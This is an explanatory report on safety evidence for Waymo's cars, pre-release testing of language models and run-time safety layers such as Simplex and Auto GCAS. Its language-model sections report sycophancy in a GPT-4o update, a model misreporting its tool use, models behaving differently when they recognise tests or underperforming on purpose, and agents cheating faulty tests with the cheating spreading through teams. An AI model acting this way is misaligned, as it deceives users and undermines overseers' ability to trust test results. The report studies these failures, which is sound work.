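The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's researchers. The largest study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the study as finding the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes at intersections compared with the benchmark of 404. The reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, where a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over the car behind.

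### Do other data agree?

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's newer cars could explain some of that gap, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with recent human-driven models (Waymo, 2024).

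The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the reportable crashes over 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

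| Source | Miles | Outcome | Observed | Expected | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claim | 9 | about 75 | 88% (77–95%) |
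| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claim | 2 | about 25 | 92% (71–99%) |

Judging crashes from descriptions is subjective, but a rough check suggests that it did not distort the IIHS result much. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged not worth reporting, while many of the crashes they had counted did not involve police. Counting every crash that involved police would have given about 180 crashes instead of 159. If the same proportion held for Waymo's driverless cars, their crash rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

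The two sources differ most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS data give about 76% fewer, based on only about five crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains a small part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems better suited to the question, but the size of the gap suggests that the benchmark depends heavily on how the area is chosen and weighted.

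### What the critics say

The most common complaint is that Waymo supplies the evidence for its own safety. Critics want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* report from July 2026. Waymo replies that federal rules oblige it to report its crashes, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that journals have reviewed its methods. Its spokesperson Ethan Teicher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the IIHS study confirmed the company's earlier results. This answers doubts about the analysis better than doubts about the data, because the IIHS researchers also used Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

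Critics also note that Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. Waymo responds with the local benchmark, which compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. But the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, for example, because the mileage data are annual averages. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but slower roads could still explain some of the difference in severity. The record also provides little evidence about driving in snow, which Waymo's current cities rarely get.

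About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which makes the injury figures harder to interpret because fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all companies injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. This is fairly convincing evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction.

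Deaths are still too rare to compare. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo agrees that it lacks the mileage, and for now it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Finally, crash rates leave out illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo's public safety figures cover crashes, not violations, and outsiders can't see how each version scored on traffic rules before release. The Michigan assessment's only check of traffic law was the single traffic light.

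### How much of this is due to testing?

Waymo's low crash rate comes from the combination of how it designed and trained the software, the systems that intervene during a drive, the remote staff who advise the cars, and the choice of routes. Testing prevents a crash only when the company acts on the result, for instance by repairing a fault or holding back a release. The Autoware roundabout repair is a documented example, though in a simulator. To estimate how much testing lowered Waymo's crash rate, we would need to know which versions its tests stopped and how those versions would have driven.

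Waymo describes its road record as after-the-fact validation of its approval process. The record partly supports this, because a process that regularly approved dangerous software would probably have led to a worse one. But good software would have produced the same record even if the tests were useless.

A bad release can also go unnoticed in the total, because Waymo combines all versions to get enough data. Its fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly four million a week. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed in use for eleven weeks, it would cause about 29 extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 79%.

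Two studies that Teoh and Kidd both worked on come closest to comparing testing with later use. In 2017 they found that cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, crashed 64% less often than human drivers while test drivers were still on board. In the 2026 study, driverless cars crashed 68% less often. The similar results are encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the software, the cities and the method of counting had all changed in between.

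Evidence from one setting also transfers only partly to the next. Jang modelled Waymo's crash rates in four cities as an insurer might, treating each software release as a possible change in risk. The model gave a city's own crash record a weight of only 12% to 46% and took the rest of each estimate from the wider data. A new version in a new city has no crash record of its own to use.

Waymo could fairly easily run the missing study comparing predicted and actual collision rates. It already predicts the collision rate of every candidate release, so it could publish each prediction and later the result. A version used for eleven weeks at the current mileage and injury-crash rate would have about 29 injury crashes, though chance alone could make the count anything from 19 to 42. The comparison would therefore reveal a prediction that was half the true rate, but not one that was 20% too low.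 Minor collisions are more common, so comparing their rates would reveal smaller errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) already compares language models' predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

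## Do tests of language models before release reveal how they will behave in use?

A language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and the same model may help with homework, legal questions and computer code. Developers can't list everything that might go wrong across so many uses, so they combine several kinds of test.

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers, marked by a person or a second model. Developers can rerun it on every new version to find anything that has got worse. In red teaming, experts try to provoke harm, for instance by disguising a request for a poison recipe as fiction. If they succeed, the developer knows that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because the experts chose prompts that were likely to cause it.

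Other tests are for agents, models that use software tools over many steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put its models in invented scenarios that tempt them to commit blackmail or frame someone for financial crimes. Finally, developers can replay past conversations and have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's.

### Asking each question once

Most question sets measure how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured how often models stay right when a question is repeated and slightly changed. They wrote 136 easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, and made three close variants of each. They ran all 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but the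 chance of getting all four versions of a task right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged only 86%.

The size of this drop depends on how the errors are spread. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time. A model that always failed the same 3% of prompts, and only those, would get all 16 right on about 88% of tasks if each bad prompt belonged to a different task. Asking each question once can't distinguish these two models. In the study, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

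If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt on one try in six, a safety tester who tries the prompt only once has an 83% chance of missing it.

Small changes of wording or layout can also hide a failure. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, in 78 of 108 tries. The other three versions produced 11 failures in 324 tries, so a test using only one of those would have shown few failures.

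The models would probably do better in ordinary use than these percentages suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Most of the errors were also harmless misreadings of an image, and people got only 91% of the original prompts right. Still, a single-try score can understate the difference between two models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points below it on consistency.

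### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

By running the same prompt many times, a tester can estimate the probability that it produces a given behaviour, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 can look harmless in a short test, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001. Larger sets of prompts usually include some with higher probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows.

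Their method works as follows.

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 prompts of the kind the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability *p*. The tester can sample many answers, or use the model's own word probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
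5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, read off ψ, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a *p* of at least 1/10,000, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1/1,000. The tenfold increase then lowers −ln *p* from 9.2 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 3.9. The tester should therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that works about once in 50 tries, although the worst prompts in the test worked only about once in 1,000.

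Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a daily failure from a yearly one. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot. Many of those were probably forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

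The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts after seeing what fails. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but the most popular models answer billions of queries a day. Developers also put filters around their models, so a harmful output in a test like this would not always reach a user.

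### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, samples prompts from real use and so avoids most of the choice that red teams and question writers have over theirs. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Language models then check the replies for each known kind, and the rate they find is the forecast for after release. Once the model is released, the same language models measure the rate in real conversations.

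The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates of misbehaviour, though they had changed the method slightly after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

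Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, covered 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the older test in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the old rates would probably correlate highly with the real ones too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11. Replay therefore seems most useful when the new model behaves differently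 from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that without those differences the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers worked out after that model's release that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it beforehand.

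OpenAI reports that it has used the method to inform mitigations and decisions about deployment. The method is much worse at detecting very rare failures, since a replay of a million conversations would probably miss something that happens once in 10 million. Outsiders lack access to the company's logs, but they can do a rough check with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

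### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A forecast of known misbehaviour does not help if nobody measures the behaviour that goes wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

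OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed its tests. Results on the fixed question sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

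The one warning came from some of the experts who try out each new model by chatting with it. They reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery, a clear case of a wrong objective. The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it judged the new model partly by the same kind of rating. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It thinks that the combination tipped the model into sycophancy.

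Users noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

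Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an extra trial with volunteers. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it comes back. Blocking releases based on testers' impressions is more useful against faults that nobody has thought to measure, but it will also delay some harmless updates.

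### When the model recognises the test

A test can measure the right behaviour and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently. This recognition is called "evaluation awareness". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares how common it is in tests and in real use. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, and searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or thought about how someone would monitor or grade it.

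| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

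The model usually recognised tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Other models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations. The models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

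Many models now consider whether they are being tested without being asked, though the ability to spot a test when asked doesn't guarantee this. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card, the report on the model's testing, which Li and colleagues cite. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage that Willison quotes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because of the model's awareness of being tested.

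Models can also recognise a test without writing that they have. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in about 29% of audit transcripts when it examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card.

The more a model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test, the more misleading the result. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests, misbehaves in 0.1% of those and misbehaves in 1% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.28%, while the rate in real use, where it does not suspect a test, is 1%. The measured rate can also be too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. They also note that a model may deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities.

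Experiments so far suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects some kinds of behaviour more than others. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises real misuse, so that suppressing it removes a useful defence. Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern, but even with the signals suppressed it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without any suppression.

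The effects are larger when researchers tell the model outright that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers, and in one of its tasks a note saying that this was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little change in behaviour when reasoning models themselves mentioned a test. The two results are compatible if models treat an explicit note as an instruction to be careful but often don't act on a passing suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that developers who base safety claims on tests should specify which kind of awareness they measured.

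The best evidence that realism helps is the replay result in the table, where the model took replayed conversations for tests no more often than real ones. But that comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a real release, the earlier turns come from an older model, which might show the new model that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that some models' transcripts look more like real use than others', even after another model has rewritten the last nine messages.

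Agent tasks are harder to make realistic, because an unreleased model can't safely send emails or delete files on live systems. OpenAI's researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, then showed a judge one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

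### Agents that see one another cheat

Even a perfectly realistic test of one model can mislead if the model will work in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete, so any agent that wrote code to pass the faulty test had cheated.

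Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Those two figures probably overstate the effect, because the cheats in these teams arose spontaneously. A problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too, whether or not they see the first cheat. Vaid dealt with this by planting records, so that the groups differed only in what the agents saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the 17 experiments. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

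How often GPT-5.6 Luna cheats depends heavily on context. Its starting rate of 44% comes from a test in which Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid left that sentence out, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

A test of a single agent misses this because an agent working alone never sees other agents' work. An agent in a team does, though it has the same training and the same rule against cheating. The 7% is a good estimate of how often agents cheat alone. Repeating the test would make that estimate more precise, but it would not measure how often they cheat in a team.

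Catching cheats did not fully stop the cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Early warnings worked better. When nothing marked the cheat as accepted, one warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

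The results may not apply to other models or kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one programming problem, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid recommends that developers let agents see other agents' graded work during testing. Developers could do this with fairly little extra work by adding a planted record to the agent tasks they already run.

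## What can a run-time layer guarantee?

The GPT-4o update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. A run-time layer can work even if nobody predicted how the main algorithm would go wrong, as long as it detects a dangerous action in time and has a safe alternative. For some physical systems, engineers can prove that the layer will always prevent the dangerous action, under certain assumptions.

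### The Simplex architecture

Most of these proofs build on a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts.

1. The main controller proposes an action. It can be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to verify it.
2. The backup controller is simple enough to verify. In a car, it might only brake to a stop.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
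4. The switching rule lets the action through if the backup could still keep the system safe from that state. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare a system with a run-time layer to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes. The student can drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

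The switch to the backup controller has to happen before harm becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can save. A car with speed *v* and braking *b* can stop within a distance *d* only if *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. At 20 m/s (45 mph) with braking of 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, so the backup must take over at least that far from the wall.

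The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. At each step, the monitor lets the main controller act only if its action would lead to another such state. Otherwise, the backup acts, and its action leads to another such state by definition. The system therefore never leaves these states, whatever the main controller outputs.

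Engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance for a simple system. For a complicated system, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it reaches a known safe state, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling at a safe height. The simulation is easier to compute but more sensitive to errors in the model, especially when it runs far ahead.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof after an update, because it makes no assumption about the main controller. This is a big advantage over road testing, where each update weakens the earlier evidence. But the advantage holds only if the update leaves the monitor, the backup and the sensors they use unchanged.

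The proof also doesn't show that the system is useful. A layer that always chose the backup would be safe, but the car might never move. Even a good layer can make the ride unpleasant if it switches back and forth or brakes as hard as possible whenever it intervenes. To avoid repeated switching, some designs keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Others don't switch, and change the proposed command only as much as safety requires. If *u*₀ is the proposed command, they choose the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² among the commands that keep the system in a safe state.

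### Unverified backups and shields

A verified backup can be hard to build, for example when many aircraft must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup can be unverified too, because a decision module checks each of the backup's plans before using it.

At every step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one and ends in a safe state. The decision module checks the sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed. The system always has a checked plan to follow, so it stays safe even if both controllers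 fail, provided that it started with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, using neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way to recover and both the backup and the module are as good as possible. Real components will fall short, so the module will sometimes interrupt the main controller unnecessarily.

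A shield is a similar layer around a controller that learns by trial and error. During training, when the controller tries many bad actions, the shield can replace unsafe ones before they reach the machine. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) notes that shields assume a safety condition that software can check exactly and a simplified model of the surroundings. These assumptions are realistic for a robot on a warehouse grid but much less so for a car on a busy street. A controller trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

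### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns common-sense driving rules into formulas that a run-time layer can check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The worst case they consider is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating, and the car behind then brakes less hard. The safe distance is

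*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if that is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the rear car's reaction time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b*₁ is the least braking it then applies, and *b*₂ is the hardest braking expected from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which happens to match the rule of thumb that drivers should stay two seconds behind the car in front. Under Mobileye's *responsibility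 sensitive safety*, if the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car stops instantly, for instance by hitting a fallen boulder | 65 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 73 m |
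| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 96 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 40 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car will hit it at about 14 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in this case. A car could avoid the problem by treating every vehicle ahead as stationary, but then it could not drive in normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, which makes sense because choosing *b*₂ partly means deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

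*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following this rule do not collide in its model. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with everything else as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gets 1.9 metres closer before the two speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard, and Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the other case.

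RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from steering into it.

### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Some F-16 fighters have carried a run-time layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain on a digital map, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre.

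In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. Pilots can turn the system off, and one said pilots would probably do so after a single needless pull-up. The designers therefore wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results,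 the designers decided not to count an activation as a nuisance if the aircraft had less than 1.5 seconds left to begin its recovery. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a component it depends on has failed.

The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that the system can save a life, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered in time without help. A single case can't show how much the system reduces the accident rate. Measuring that would require comparing ground collisions per flight hour with and without the system, for similar aircraft and missions. To count rescues, someone would also have to judge whether each pilot would have recovered alone, and the flight data for that judgement belong to the system's makers and users. Hobbs, who recounts the 2016 case, works for the US Air Force, which flies the aircraft.

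Auto GCAS guards against the errors of human pilots, not those of learned software. The proof would be the same for a neural network, but a network might fly close to the limit much more often and so test the monitor's assumptions harder. Ground collisions are also unusually easy to prevent, because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and there is usually empty sky above. A car has to avoid obstacles that move and can't be mapped in advance, and it usually has no similar empty space to escape into.

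### What the proof takes for granted

The monitor has to detect where things are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for cars that finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *x* is its distance from the car and *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the range at which detection is certain. The layer also can't tell a child from a traffic cone, so it can't allow for the chance that the child may run.

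Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death in a billion hours of driving, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensors. Their argument depends on at least two sensing systems failing independently. Such independence is as hard to show for sensors as it was for the multiple versions of a program that Butler and Finelli discussed.

Even with perfect sensors, the monitor's predictions depend on a model of the world. Musau and colleagues predict every position that a one-tenth-scale racing car could reach over a short period, but they assume that an opponent will keep its speed and direction, which is false if the opponent swerves. For a full-sized car, the model must include the brakes, tyres, slope and road surface. Koopman and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 25 m/s on ice would need to stay more than half a kilometre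 behind a car on a good surface, a gap that no one would accept on a dry road.

One proposal divides driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own proven safe distance. The car can then follow more closely on dry roads, but the guarantee holds only if it chooses the right category. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance continuously, using a vision-language model to judge the road surface and visibility. This is more flexible, but the safety check now relies on a learned system, when it was supposed to be independent of one. If the model mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the calculated distance will be far too short.

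A layer also protects only against the dangers its rule covers. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route it could not finish. A Simplex layer that checked for collisions and similar local dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as with no layer. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73%, but it had been designed for the kinds of fault tested. Waymo's school-bus fault is a real example of the same gap, because the company's collision avoidance did not cover it.

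### When stopping is dangerous

The obvious backup for a car is to stop, but the proof holds only if stopping is safe. Stopping is often unsafe because the driver behind may not brake in time.

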